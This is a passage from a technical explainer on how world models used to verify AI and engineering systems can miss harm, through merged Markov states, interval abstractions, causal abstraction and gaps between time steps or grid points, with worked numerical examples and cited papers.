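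This limit is far more useful than the 0.005 that the town would need if nobody knew how exposure was distributed. Like a reactor's limit, it also needs allowances for error. Suppose the analyst allows 20% for homes that nobody measured and 10% for the instruments. The limit on the mean is then 5.3 if she multiplies the allowances and 5.7 if she combines them statistically.

The factor of 7.1 describes the town on one occasion, but a guarantee must be based on the highest factor that could occur in any situation it covers. If the wind concentrated the same extra exposure on 100 residents instead of 200, each would receive 107 and the factor would be 13.4, while the mean would still be 8. An analyst who has measured only one distribution cannot rule this out.

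She therefore needs a reason why the distribution cannot get worse. In a reactor, each rod contains a known amount of uranium within a known tolerance, and operators can move the control rods only within set limits. For the town, a meteorologist's evidence about how widely a plume must spread could provide such a reason. Many harms from AI systems have no such bound. A lending system, for instance, has no physical limit on how much it can concentrate its mistakes on a few customers, so a peaking factor from last year's records describes only what has happened so far.

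The town would also need regular checks. Fixed monitors in each district could reveal a shift in the distribution, and a monthly survey of individual homes could measure the peak. If the survey found a peaking factor of 8, the limit on the mean would fall to 50 / 8 = 6.25, and the plant should have an agreed deadline for cutting its releases. A monthly survey is frequent enough only if the distribution changes slowly, as it does in a reactor core. A system that can reshape the distribution to its own advantage may change it too quickly for monthly surveys.

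## Merging states in a probabilistic model and bounding the error

A peaking factor covers unevenness in a quantity that a model averages. Many world models instead consist mainly of a list of possible states and the probability of each move from one state to another. If these probabilities depend only on the current state, the model is a *Markov chain*. The list can be too long to check, so modellers merge states under one label, even though some of the merged states may be much more likely than others to lead to harm.

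Suppose an AI system schedules maintenance for 1,000 household boilers. Its world model has two states for a boiler, "normal" and "leaked". The normal state merges 900 intact boilers, which cannot leak, with 100 that have a cracked part. Each cracked boiler has a 10% chance per month of leaking carbon monoxide into the home. On average, 1% of normal boilers leak in the first month, so the modeller gives the merged state a 1% chance of leaking every month. Over ten months, the merged model predicts that 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% of the boilers will leak. The true figure depends on what happens to the cracks, which the model does not record:

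| What happens to the cracks | Boilers that leak within ten months |
|---|---|
| No boiler cracks or gets repaired | 0.1 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) = 6.5% |
| Repairs and new cracks keep 10% of normal boilers cracked | 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% |
| Every intact boiler cracks at the start | 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% |

In the first row, cracked boilers leave the normal state when they leak, so the remaining normal boilers become safer on average. By the start of the tenth month, only 4.1% of them are cracked. The merged model overstates the total, but it still gives every household a 9.6% risk, even though the 100 households with cracked boilers face a 65% risk and the others face none.

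### When merging loses nothing

John Kemeny and Laurie Snell found the exact condition for merging states without error, called *lumpability*. For any two merged states A and B, every member of A must have the same total probability of moving into B in one step. The mix of members inside A can then change without affecting the predictions. If boilers of two makes both had a 1% chance of leaking each month, the modeller could merge the makes, whatever share of homes had each. Cracked and intact boilers fail the condition because their chances of leaking are 10% and zero.

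Lumpability only guarantees correct probabilities for the merged states. A model that merged "normal" and "leaked" into one state would meet the condition exactly, since every boiler is certain to stay in that state, but leaks would not show up in it. The modeller therefore has to keep harmful and harmless states separate before checking for lumpability.

Few large models are lumpable in a way that saves much work, so researchers also look for other exact reductions. *Finding the Smallest Possible Exact Aggregation of a Markov Chain* (2025) does not require the smaller model to be a Markov chain. In *The Arnoldi Aggregation for Approximate Transient Distributions of Markov Chains* (2025), a reduced state can represent any portion of any original state. The resulting model is either exact or free of error for a certain number of steps. A human reviewer would struggle to judge a state that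 blends parts of many situations, though such models may work well for a computer.

### A bound that grows with every step

If the members of a merged state behave almost alike, an analyst can bound the error. Let *e* be the largest difference, for any member, between the true and the merged probability of any event in the next step. The analyst imagines running both models side by side from the same merged state. The two models agree on at least 1 − *e* of the probability, so she can match their random draws to make them move to the same merged state with at least that probability. By the union bound, the chance that they separate at some point in *T* steps is at most *T* × *e*. As long as they stay together, they agree on whether harm has occurred, so

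|true probability of harm − merged probability of harm| ≤ *T* × *e*

The chance that they stay together throughout is at least (1 − *e*)^*T*, so the bound improves slightly to 1 − (1 − *e*)^*T*. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (2017) proves that some pairs of models reach this bound, so no better formula holds for all models.

For the boilers, *e* is 9 percentage points, the gap between a cracked boiler's 10% and the merged 1%. Over ten months, the simple bound on the error is 90 points and the better one is 61 points. Adding 61 to the merged prediction gives an upper limit of 71%. This limit is valid, since the worst case is 65%, but it is too high to help an operator show that leaks are rare.

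The method works much better when members are similar. Suppose some normal boilers have a 0.9% chance of leaking each month and others 1.1%, and the merged model uses 1%. Then *e* is 0.1 points:

| Period | Merged prediction | Range from *T* × *e* | Range if all boilers were of one kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 9.6% | 8.6–10.6% | 8.6–10.5% |
| 10 years | 70.1% | 58.1–82.1% | 66.2–73.5% |

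The bound is nearly exact after ten months but more than three times too wide after ten years, because it adds a full monthly error even when most boilers have already leaked and the model can no longer be wrong about them. A system that makes one decision a second for a year takes about 31.5 million steps. For the bound to guarantee a total error below 1 in 10,000, *e* would have to be about 3 in a trillion, which nobody could establish by measuring.

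### Using what is known about the mix

The bound of 61 points holds however many boilers are cracked. *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (Michel and Siegle, 2024) derives a bound that uses the starting mix and the detailed probabilities. It compares the detailed model after one step with what the merged model implies if the mix inside each merged state stays fixed.

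Suppose no new cracks form. After one month, 900 boilers are intact, 90 are cracked and 10 have leaked. The merged model also has 10 leaks, but it divides the other 990 boilers in the old proportions, into 891 intact and 99 cracked. This puts 9 of the 1,000 boilers in the wrong state, an error of 0.9 percentage points. Later steps can move this error between states but cannot enlarge it, because the transition probabilities out of each state add up to 1. The error after ten months is therefore at most 9 points, so the true share of leaks, which is 6.5%, must lie between 0.6% and 18.6%.

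This range holds only if the starting mix is right. If 30% of boilers were cracked at the start instead of 10%, the analyst would have to add another 20 points. Michel and Siegle keep this initial error separate from the error that builds up step by step, and a reviewer should ask for both. They show that a chain with a single long-run mix can always be merged into one state with no step-by-step error by using that mix as the weights. The merged model is still useless for predicting what happens next from any other starting point.

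A newer method tightens the bound by using the result that the verifier cares about. *Harmonic-Mean Aggregation of Continuous-Time Markov Chains with Reachability Error Bounds* (Hu, Taylor and Zhang, 2026) studies chains in which moves happen at random times. In its example, a system can pass through two temporary states before ending in one of two final states. If we treat one of the final states as harmful, the chance of ending there is 1/8 from the first temporary state and 1/4 from the second. After merging the temporary states, the chance is 1/6. The merged model therefore overestimates the risk for a system that starts in the first state and underestimates it for one that starts in the second.

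Hu and colleagues average the members' waiting times rather than their speeds, so members where the system stays longer count for more. For each merged state, they then track two quantities, the error in its average and the spread of its members around that average. In the example, the error for the first temporary state is 1/24, with 1/60 from the average and 1/40 from the spread. The analyst can bound both quantities using the merged model's predictions and coefficients calculated in advance from the detailed model, without solving the detailed model. Lean, a proof-checking program, has verified the proofs, so the bound is very likely valid. An analyst still has to calculate it for her own model to see whether it is tight enough.

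#### Errors that grow by themselves

The error measures so far count misplaced probability the same wherever it ends up. *Wasserstein error bounds for aggregations of continuous-time Markov chains* (Michel, 2025) uses the *Wasserstein distance*, which also accounts for how far the probability would have to move to correct the error. If the states are exposure levels and the true level is 8, predicting 9 is a smaller error than predicting 50.

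With this measure, an old error can grow even if merging adds nothing new. Some chains bring two slightly different predictions closer together over time, and others drive them apart. Suppose merging adds an error of 0.01 a month:

| How the chain affects existing errors | Bound after 12 months | Bound after 60 months |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks them at a rate of 10% a month | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Leaves them unchanged | 0.12 | 0.60 |
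| Enlarges them at a rate of 10% a month | 0.23 | 40 |

Michel found chains in the literature for which the bound explodes in this way. But where errors shrink, the bound levels off, so a guarantee could cover many years. A small Wasserstein distance doesn't guarantee a small error in the number of injuries. If injury begins above 50, a model that places someone at 50 instead of 51 is almost right by this measure, but it misses the injury.

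### Keeping the worst member

The other repair is to replace the merged state's single probability for each move with the range of its members' probabilities. An *interval Markov chain* gives a lowest and a highest probability for each move. *Robustly Complete Finite-State Abstractions for Verification of Stochastic Systems* (2022) requires this interval to contain the true probability for every member of the merged state. The interval chain is then a sound abstraction because it allows every behavior of the detailed chain.

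For the boilers, the monthly chance of leaking lies between 0% and 10%. To find the highest possible risk, the verifier assumes the worst value in the interval at every step. Let *U*ₜ be the highest chance of a leak within *t* months. A boiler either leaks in the first month or has *t* − 1 months left, so

*U*ₜ = 0.1 + 0.9 × *U*ₜ₋₁, with *U*₀ = 0

After ten months this gives 65%, the same as the worst case in the first table. The lowest possible risk is 0%. The result needs no assumption about the mix, so it holds even if every intact boiler cracks, but the modeller does have to know the worst kind of boiler. If a few boilers have a second defect and a 30% chance of leaking, the interval and the guarantee are both wrong.

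Interval chains fit the guaranteed-safe AI framework well, since world models in that framework may return a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Modellers also use interval chains when they divide a continuous quantity, such as temperature, into cells.

#### Why the intervals become too wide

An interval chain can allow combinations of probabilities that no member has. Suppose that each month a cracked boiler has a 10% chance of leaking, a 30% chance of being shut down safely by a sensor, and a 60% chance of carrying on. Intact boilers always carry on. The interval for leaking is then 0% to 10%, and the interval for a safe shutdown is 0% to 30%. The verifier's worst case combines a 10% chance of leaking with no chance of a shutdown, which again gives a 65% chance of a leak within ten months. But a cracked boiler has only a 25% chance of leaking in that time, because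 the sensor will probably shut it down first.

*Abstract Interpretation for Probabilistic Termination of Biological Systems* (2009) gives a similar example from a model of reacting molecules, where the intervals include a set of probabilities that matches no real behaviour. A modeller can avoid this by listing the members' actual sets of probabilities and letting the verifier choose among them. For the boilers, the verifier would choose between "intact" and "cracked with a sensor" each month, and the upper limit would fall to the correct 25%. Listing the sets is practical for two kinds of boiler but not for millions of states.

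*Approximate Abstractions of Markov Chains with Interval Decision Processes* (Zacchia Lun, Wheatley and colleagues, 2018) uses intervals to get a smaller one-step error than an ordinary merged chain of the same size. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) groups the possible destinations into clusters of any shape and uses several layers of intervals, which can rule out some of the impossible combinations. Both kinds of model still let the verifier pick the worst value at every step, so small excesses can add up over a long period.

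### Splitting the state

Splitting the merged state can often help more than refining the bound. Suppose the boiler model has three states, "intact", "cracked" and "leaked", and maintenance records show that at most 2% of intact boilers crack each month. A boiler that cracks in one month can leak from the next month.

| Model | Range for leaks within ten months |
|---|---|
| Merged, with an interval of 0–10% for leaking | 0–65% |
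| Split, with an interval of 0–2% for cracking | 6.5–12.4% |

The split model also shows which households are most at risk. A household with a cracked boiler has a 65% chance of a leak, and one with an intact boiler has at most a 6.6% chance. The specification can therefore cap each household's risk, and the system could meet that cap only by repairing the cracked boilers quickly.

The remaining uncertainty comes from facts that engineers can check. If inspections showed only that at most 20% of boilers were cracked at the start, the upper limit would rise to 18.3%. The modeller can bound the total without knowing which boilers are cracked, but the system would need that information to repair them.

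Splitting every merged state would bring back the original model, so modellers have to choose which ones to split. Michel and Siegle's more precise bound multiplies each merged state's error by the probability of being in that state, then adds up the products. The state with the largest product is a natural one to split first. But if the specification concerns a rare catastrophe, the modeller should also check states that the system seldom visits but that lead directly to harm.

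### Merging causes that have different effects

A model may also merge the actions a system can take. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) gives the example of two kinds of cholesterol. LDL raises the rate of heart disease and HDL lowers it, so the effect of raising "total cholesterol" depends on which kind increases. Most theories of causal abstraction, which study when a simple causal model can stand in for a detailed one, rule out this merger because their *abstract invariance condition* lets a modeller merge two values only if they have the same effects on everything downstream.

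The main example in the paper is about insurance. Two companies offer three plans, and the plan determines the chance that a claim is approved:

| | Plan 1 (cheap) | Plan 2 (cheap) | Plan 3 (expensive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a claim is approved | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Share of company A's customers | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Share of company B's customers | 10% | 40% | 50% |

A data scientist merges plans 1 and 2 as "cheap" and asks how buying a cheap plan affects approval. The question has no single answer, because the chance of approval is 90% under plan 1 and 10% under plan 2. Xia and Bareinboim treat "cheap" as a random choice between the two plans, in the proportions that each company sells them. At company A, four out of five cheap plans are plan 1, so the chance of approval is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%. At company B it is 26%. If each company has half the customers, as in the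 model, the overall chance is 50%. The paper gives 59.6% because it weights the companies 70 to 30 in that step.

Merging also changes the causal diagram. In the detailed model, the company affects approval only through the plan. After the merge, customers with a "cheap" plan have different chances of approval at different companies, so the diagram needs a new arrow from company to approval. Xia and Bareinboim prove that adding such arrows is enough to make causal calculations with the merged variables correct. An analyst who kept the old diagram could wrongly conclude that the choice of company does not affect approval for customers with a cheap plan.

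Their method gives correct averages as long as the two plans keep their usual shares, which a safety guarantee often cannot assume. Suppose an AI system buys insurance for its users and is told to choose a cheap plan. If plan 2 costs slightly less than plan 1, the system may choose it every time, and then only 10% of claims will be approved. A verifier that knows only that the plan is "cheap" should therefore use the whole range from 10% to 90%. Even when the 74% average is right, each customer's chance of approval is either 90% or 10%, depending on the plan.

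Sometimes the modeller can remove the problem without adding any states. Plans 1 and 3 have the same chance of approval, so merging them and keeping plan 2 separate loses no information about claims, and the variable still has only two values. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) describes two ways to group the values of a variable in the middle of a causal chain, either by how they respond to the cause before them or by their effect on what comes after. A specification that limits rejected claims needs values grouped by their effect. Merging plans 1 and 3 would be a poor choice for a specification that limits what customers pay, because their prices differ.

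## Covering the gaps between time steps and grid points

A model can miss harm that happens between the moments it represents, even if it keeps every state separate. Suppose a vehicle travels at 20 m/s towards an obstacle 1 m thick, and a verifier checks its position every 0.1 s. The vehicle moves 2 m between checks. If it is 0.5 m in front of the obstacle at one check, it is 0.5 m past it at the next, so the verifier finds no collision.

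### The margin that closes the gap

Every moment is within 0.05 s of the nearest check, and the vehicle moves at most 20 × 0.05 = 1 m in that time. If the vehicle is more than 1 m from the obstacle at every check, it cannot touch the obstacle between checks. The margin is half the speed times the time step.

The same reasoning works for any *safety function* *h*, a number that is zero or more when the system is safe and negative when it is not. It could be the distance to an obstacle, or a vessel's pressure limit minus its pressure. If *h* never changes faster than *L* per second and the checks are *T* seconds apart, then

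*h* ≥ *L* × *T* / 2 at every check ensures *h* ≥ 0 at every moment

If the pressure in a vessel can change by at most 0.6 bar per second and a sensor reads it once a second, keeping every reading at least 0.3 bar below the limit ensures that the pressure doesn't exceed the limit between readings.

This margin relies on checks at both ends of each interval. A controller that must act now has only the latest reading, so its margin has to cover the distance travelled in a whole step, which is 2 m for the vehicle. *Bounded epsilon-Reach Set Computation* (2012) gives a rule for choosing the step. Any error in the calculated position is subtracted from the margin, and the step must be shorter than the time it takes to cover the remaining distance at top speed. With a margin of 1 m and an error of 0.2 m, the vehicle's step must be shorter than 0.04 s.

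The same method covers gaps between points in space. Suppose a town has sensors on a square grid, 100 m apart. The centre of each square is farthest from any sensor, at 71 m. If exposure changes by at most 0.1 units per metre, the level there can be up to 7.1 units above the nearest reading, so every reading must be at or below 42.9 to ensure that no one's exposure exceeds 50. For the same spacing, the largest distance to a grid point grows with the square root of the number of variables, so a grid over 100 variables needs ten times the margin of a grid over one.

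All of this depends on *L*. A vehicle has a top speed, but a valve can open almost instantly, and a plume of gas can have a sharp edge. Past records are a poor basis for estimating *L* because they come from the same sensors, which miss any change that starts and ends between two readings.

### What checks at discrete moments miss

Schutz, Vallon and colleagues (2025), in *On Sampling Time and Invariance*, study a simple system that behaves like a cart on a track. In metres and seconds, the cart must stay within 10 m of the centre and below 10 m/s, and it can brake or accelerate at up to 10 m/s². Suppose it is 9 m from the centre and moving outwards at 6 m/s. It needs 1.8 m to stop and has 1 m left, so no controller can save it. A verifier with a step of 1.5 s nevertheless finds a plan that meets every limit:

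| Time | Distance from the centre | Velocity outwards | Action for the next 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 9 m | 6 m/s | Accelerate inwards at 10 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 6.75 m | −9 m/s | Slow down at 6 m/s² |
| 3 s | 0 m | 0 m/s | None |

The cart actually reaches 10.8 m after 0.6 s. With a step of 0.5 s, the verifier would have calculated its position as 10.75 m and rejected the plan. Schutz and colleagues calculated every state from which the cart can stay within its limits at each step size. The set for 1.5 s contains every state in the set for 0.5 s plus additional states, which wrongly suggests that a slower controller is safer.

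They fix this by keeping the model's 0.5 s step and enforcing the limits at each one, while letting the controller change its action only every *M* steps. They prove that the set of safe states then never grows as *M* increases. To cover the real system, they add an error term that grows until the next measurement and then resets. Someone still has to supply a bound on that error that accounts for movement within each 0.5 s step.

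Mazouz, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous-Time Gaussian Belief Trees for Motion Planning*, measured how much such gaps can matter. Their simulated robots receive position readings only at intervals, so uncertainty about where they are grows between readings. A plan had to keep the combined probability of being inside an obstacle or exceeding the control limits below 10% at every moment. They compared a planner that checks this only when readings arrive with one that checks along the whole path:

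| Simulated environment | Limit broken, checks at readings only | Limit broken, checks along the path |
|---|---|---|
| Least constrained | 39% | 0% |
| Second | 86% | 2% |
| Third | 96% | 3% |
| Most constrained | 100% | 9% |

A different search algorithm gave almost the same results, and average planning times differed by less than 1.5 s. The planners also differ in how they model the robot's movement, so missed moments may not explain the whole gap. Even the better planner checks only a finer grid of moments, so its result is exact at those moments and approximate between them. Mazouz and colleagues leave an exact certificate to future work, and it would need a known *L*. The chance of a collision at some point on the journey can also be much higher than the limit that holds at each moment.

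### Enlarging reachable sets

Instead of checking single paths, a verifier can calculate the *reachable set*, which contains every state the system could be in. *Reach Set Approximation through Decomposition with Low-dimensional Sets and High-dimensional Matrices* (2018) explains that a discrete-time calculation covers the system only at the time steps. Covering the time between them takes a wider set:

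1. The verifier takes the set of possible starting states.
2. It calculates where that set will be one step later.
3. It widens the later set to allow for curved paths and for outside influences during the step.
4. It takes the *convex hull* of the two sets, the smallest shape without dents that contains both. This block contains every state the system can pass through during the step.
5. It moves the block forward one step at a time, adds the effect of further outside influences, and checks each block against the safe region.

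Suppose the vehicle starts somewhere in the first 0.5 m of a road, and an obstacle covers the stretch from 0.75 m to 1.75 m. After 0.1 s the vehicle is between 2 m and 2.5 m. Neither set of positions touches the obstacle, but their hull, which runs from 0 to 2.5 m, does.

If every block is safe, the system is safe at every moment up to the end of the period, for every allowed starting state and influence. The method assumes a linear model with the right coefficients and known bounds on outside influences. The widened blocks contain states that the system can't reach, so a failed check doesn't prove that the system is unsafe. *Over-approximating reachable tubes of linear time-varying systems* (2021) proves for its own version of the method that this excess shrinks in proportion to the time step. Halving the step therefore roughly halves the excess but doubles the number of blocks.

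Bjørn, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation*, use small steps only where the system comes close to its limit. Their algorithm starts with a large step. If a block overlaps the unsafe region, the algorithm goes back and halves the step, and after several successful steps it tries a larger one again. They compared it with two standard methods that use a fixed step:

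| Model | Variables | Fixed steps | Adaptive steps | Faster fixed-step method | Adaptive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 48 | 10,000 | 239 | 0.15 s | 0.009 s |
| Heat flow | 200 | 20,000 | 28 | 4.7 s | 0.18 s |
| Space station | 270 | 33,334 | 1,042 | 2.9 s | 0.33 s |
| Electrical circuit | 578 | 50,000 | 971 | 123 s | 2.6 s |

They prove that if the algorithm fails, the same method with the smallest step throughout would fail too, so the algorithm's speed does not reduce what it can certify. One fixed-step method could not verify the space station model. Bjørn and colleagues note that smaller steps might not have helped, because taking more steps also lets more error accumulate.

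### Barrier functions for controllers that act at intervals

Reachable sets test a finished design. A *barrier function* keeps a system safe while it runs, by limiting how fast *h* may fall as it approaches zero. A common condition is

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*α* × *h*

where *α* is a positive constant. The permitted speed of approach drops to zero at the boundary, so *h* never becomes negative.

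This holds only if the controller adjusts its action continuously. Real controllers usually hold each action constant until the next reading, which engineers call a *zero-order hold*. Suppose *α* is 20 per second and a vehicle is 1 m from a wall, so the condition allows 20 m/s. Under continuous control, the vehicle would keep slowing as it approached and never reach the wall. If the controller instead holds 20 m/s for 0.1 s, the vehicle hits the wall after 0.05 s.

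A barrier condition written for discrete time does not solve this. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) explains that such a condition sets a minimum for *h* at the next step instead of limiting how fast *h* falls. The vehicle that passes through the obstacle satisfies the condition because its distance is 0.5 m at both checks.

Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, add a margin to the condition. If *M* is the fastest rate at which the rate of change of *h* can itself fall, the controller must choose an action at each reading such that

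rate of change of *h* ≥ −*γh* / *T* + *MT* / 2

where *γ* is a constant between 0 and 1. To see why this works, let *h*₀ be the value at the reading. After a time *τ* within the step, *h* is at least *h*₀ + *τ* × (its rate of change at the reading) − *Mτ*²/2. Putting in the condition gives

*h* ≥ (1 − *γτ*/*T*) × *h*₀ + *Mτ*(*T* − *τ*) / 2

Neither term can be negative while *τ* is between 0 and *T*, so *h* stays at or above zero throughout the step.

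The price is a strip along the boundary, *MT*²/(2*γ*) wide, where the system may not come any closer. If *M* is 8 m/s², *T* is 0.1 s and *γ* is 1, the strip is 4 cm wide. Halving the step cuts it to 1 cm. Breeden and colleagues calculated the smallest possible strip under three proofs for a simulated robot that steers around an obstacle with a radius of 10 units:

| Time step | Earlier proof | Proof from maximum speed | Proof with *M* |
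|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 0.54 | 0.013 |
| 0.01 | 420 | 0.054 | 0.00013 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.0054 | 0.0000013 |

All three proofs are valid for the same robot, so a huge margin may come from a loose proof rather than a dangerous system. An overly large margin can still make a system useless. In a corridor 0.3 units wide, the robot got through only with the margin from the proof that uses *M*.

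That method works best when the controller sets the speed directly. *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (Liu, Xiao and Belta, 2025) extends it to systems where the controller sets only the acceleration, as a car's pedals do. The extension adds the same kind of term, half the time step times a bound on the second derivative. The guarantee covers every moment, provided the bound is right and a permitted action always exists. When several limits apply at once, the stricter conditions may contradict each other and leave no permitted action, so the method lets the controller adjust how strict each condition is.

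Faster sampling can sometimes remove the strip. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that a modified controller can keep the system inside the original safe set if it samples fast enough and can influence *h* everywhere on the boundary.

Errors in the readings also grow between samples. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) bounds this growth with an exponential formula. Suppose a position estimate is within 10 cm at a reading, errors grow at a rate of up to 2 per second, and disturbances add up to 0.5 m/s. The bound is 14 cm after 0.05 s and 18 cm after 0.1 s. If the next reading comes 0.1 s later, a barrier function has to use the 18 cm bound.

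### Dividing the state space into cells

A *shield* lists the actions that a controller may take in each state and blocks all others. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *UPPAAL COSHY*, describe a tool that builds shields for systems with continuous variables. The underlying method divides the state space into rectangular cells:

1. It marks every cell that lies entirely within the safe region.
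2. For each marked cell and each action, it finds all the cells that the system could reach by the next decision from any point in the cell.
3. It unmarks every cell in which each action could lead to an unmarked cell.
4. It repeats the third step until nothing changes. In the cells that remain, the shield allows only actions that always lead to other remaining cells.

If the first two steps are exact, a theorem guarantees that the shield keeps the continuous system safe, whichever allowed action the controller chooses. The method is conservative because one bad point rules out a whole cell, much as a merged state takes the risk of its worst member. The paper's main example is a ball that a player must hit to keep it bouncing. With a coarser grid, the shield allowed fewer actions, or none.

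The guarantee covers only the moments when the controller acts. This is enough for the ball, because a hit works only at a height of 4 m or more, so a ball that has come to rest will still be at rest at the next decision. But a vehicle could pass through an obstacle between two decisions. The modeller can catch this by adding a variable that records a collision and never resets.

#### How a shield becomes unsound

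UPPAAL COSHY approximates the first two steps, because no algorithm can carry them out exactly for every system the tool accepts. It simulates each action from a few evenly spaced points in each cell.

Suppose a cell covers 3 m of road and the tool tests points at 0, 1.5 and 3 m. An obstacle between 2 m and 2.5 m touches none of them, so the tool marks the cell as safe. The simulations can also miss a destination that the system reaches only from an untested point, in which case the cells are not a sound abstraction of the system. Testing more points makes a miss less likely but never rules it out.

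Random outcomes make this worse. If an action goes wrong 1% of the time, 20 simulations from one point have an 82% chance of missing the failure (0.99²⁰).

A margin can fix the first error. The tested points are 1.5 m apart, so if each is more than 0.75 m from any obstacle, the whole cell is clear. In the example, the points at 1.5 m and 3 m are both 0.5 m from the obstacle, so the tool would reject the cell. To cover the destinations, *Computing finite abstractions with robustness margins via local reachable set over-approximation* (2015) calculates a set that contains every state reachable from anywhere in the cell, during the step and at its end.

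A shield can also be unsound because the user left a variable out of the grid. The tool then gives that variable its starting value in every simulation. This is harmless for a counter that only records cost, or for a clock that is always zero when the player acts. But suppose a tank holds 3 units of water, and the outflow varies between 1 and 4 units per step. If the user omits the outflow and its starting value is 1, the tool calculates that 2 units will remain with the pump off, so it allows the pump to stay off, even though the tank would run dry at peak outflow. Brorholt and colleagues warn about such omissions. A user can avoid the error by including the variable or by simulating its worst value.

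The user also has to decide how to treat states outside the grid. One option is to count them all as safe, which permits more actions but assumes that nothing bad happens there.

#### The benchmarks

| Model | Cells | Time to build the shield | Regions after compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 218 s | 2,972 |
| Voltage converter | 136,800 | 1,430 s | 571 |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 82 s | 60 |
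| Water tank | 168 | 0.1 s | 24 |

The last column comes from a separate algorithm that merges neighbouring cells that allow the same actions, without changing the shield's behaviour. Choosing different variables can save even more. When Brorholt and colleagues described the ball by its energy instead of its height, they needed only 1,300 cells and 5 seconds.

They found no unsafe runs in 10,000 trials of each shield. Without a shield, a strategy trained only to avoid the penalty for hitting the ball never hit it, and all 10,000 runs were unsafe. For the shielded ball, they put the failure rate at no more than 0.053% with 99% confidence, or about one run in 1,900. (They state elsewhere that all the shields are at least 99.47% safe, probably a misprint for 99.947%.) This is good evidence that the sampling errors are small in these models, but showing a limit of 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence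 would take about 53,000 runs without a failure. The trials are also weak evidence about other strategies that the shield permits, which may spend more time in the cells where the shield is wrong.

### Verifying learned controllers

When the controller is a neural network, the verifier also has to bound the network's output for every state in a set. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) does this at each reading, for all the states the system might be in. It then holds the control constant and calculates a set that covers the system's movement until the next reading.

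Many tools for verifying neural networks work only in discrete time. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) uses such a tool and adds two error bounds, one for the time step and one for the network that approximates the system's dynamics. The discrete result also applies to the continuous system if both bounds hold throughout the region where the system operates.

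Simplifying the controller can also help. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) cites research in which coarsely rounding a network's inputs often reduced performance only slightly. The network then has one output for each cell of inputs, which makes its behaviour much easier to bound. If verification over several steps still fails, the paper's method turns the failure into constraints for repairing the controller.

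When developers have recorded runs of a system but no equations for it, they can still derive a barrier function. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025) does this from the recorded runs, with a probabilistic guarantee that covers only the sampled moments. Extending the guarantee to the time between samples requires a limit on how fast the system changes, which developers cannot prove from the recordings alone.

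### Halving the step

Anyone judging a guarantee can test for these gaps by keeping the controller unchanged and checking its behaviour at half the step. The cart's plan passes at 1.5 s, but at 0.75 s the cart is 10.69 m from the centre. Checking the vehicle every 0.05 s instead of every 0.1 s shows it in the middle of the obstacle. A violation at the smaller step shows that the original guarantee held only at the moments checked.

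Finding no violation is weaker evidence than finding one. Even with a check every 0.05 s, a vehicle that moves 1 m per step could pass through an obstacle 0.4 m thick between two checks. Only a margin or an enlarged set rules this out.

A different test is to halve the time step at which the controller acts or a simulation calculates movement, which should shrink any violations caused by the step. *Exact-Safe MPPI* (2026) proves safety in continuous time for a robot planner but warns that simulated paths can still leave the safe set when the steps are too long. In its experiments, shorter steps reduced these errors, and none remained at 2 milliseconds.

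*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) reports violation rates below 2% for a group of learned controllers with a continuous-time proof. Some of these violations come from the time step and become rarer as it shrinks. The rest persist because the limits cover only each agent's nearest neighbours, there are more limits than controls, and the estimates of the neighbours' positions contain errors.

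*OcclusionCBF* (2026) proves safety for a robot among hidden moving obstacles at every moment of its look-ahead period, but says that the working version enforces the limits only at sampled moments, so violations could still occur between them. When a paper doesn't say which version its proof covers, a reviewer should ask for the lowest value of *h* at several step sizes. If that value keeps falling as the step shrinks, a formal refinement study can estimate the value it will settle at.

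## Estimating what happens inside a grid cell in climate and other multiscale models

A margin based on the fastest possible change works only if places close together must have similar values. Rainfall doesn't meet this condition, because a thunderstorm can flood one district and leave the next one dry. If hourly rainfall can differ by 20 mm between places a kilometre apart, the margin for a grid cell 100 km wide, whose corners are 71 km from its centre, is about 1,400 mm, far more than any storm drops in an hour. Climate modellers therefore estimate what happens inside a cell instead of bounding every possibility. They use a *parameterization*, a formula that estimates the effect of processes too small for the grid from the grid's values.

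### Why averaging leaves an unknown term

A climate model divides the atmosphere into cells and calculates how each cell's average wind, temperature and humidity change. The models in CMIP6, the latest round of an international comparison, typically have cells 50 to 100 km wide (Saint-Martin, Geoffroy and Dayon 2026, *Global kilometer-scale climate simulations*). A model can directly represent much of the rising air in storm clouds only if its cells are less than about 5 km wide. Halving the width of the cells quadruples their number and usually requires a time step about half as long, so it takes about eight times as much computing.

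Averaging also changes the equations. Let *w* be the speed at which air rises and *q* the moisture it holds, so that their product is the upward transport of moisture that feeds clouds. Each is the cell's average plus a local deviation, *w* = *W* + *w*′ and *q* = *Q* + *q*′. The deviations average to zero, so

average of *wq* = *WQ* + average of *w*′*q*′

The grid stores each cell's average vertical speed, *W*, and average humidity, *Q*, but not the moisture transport caused by variations within the cell. Suppose half of a cell rises at 1 m/s with 12 g of water vapour per kilogram of air, and the other half sinks at 1 m/s with 8 g/kg. The average speed is zero, so *WQ* is zero, but the true average transport is 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 8 = 2 (g/kg)(m/s) upwards.

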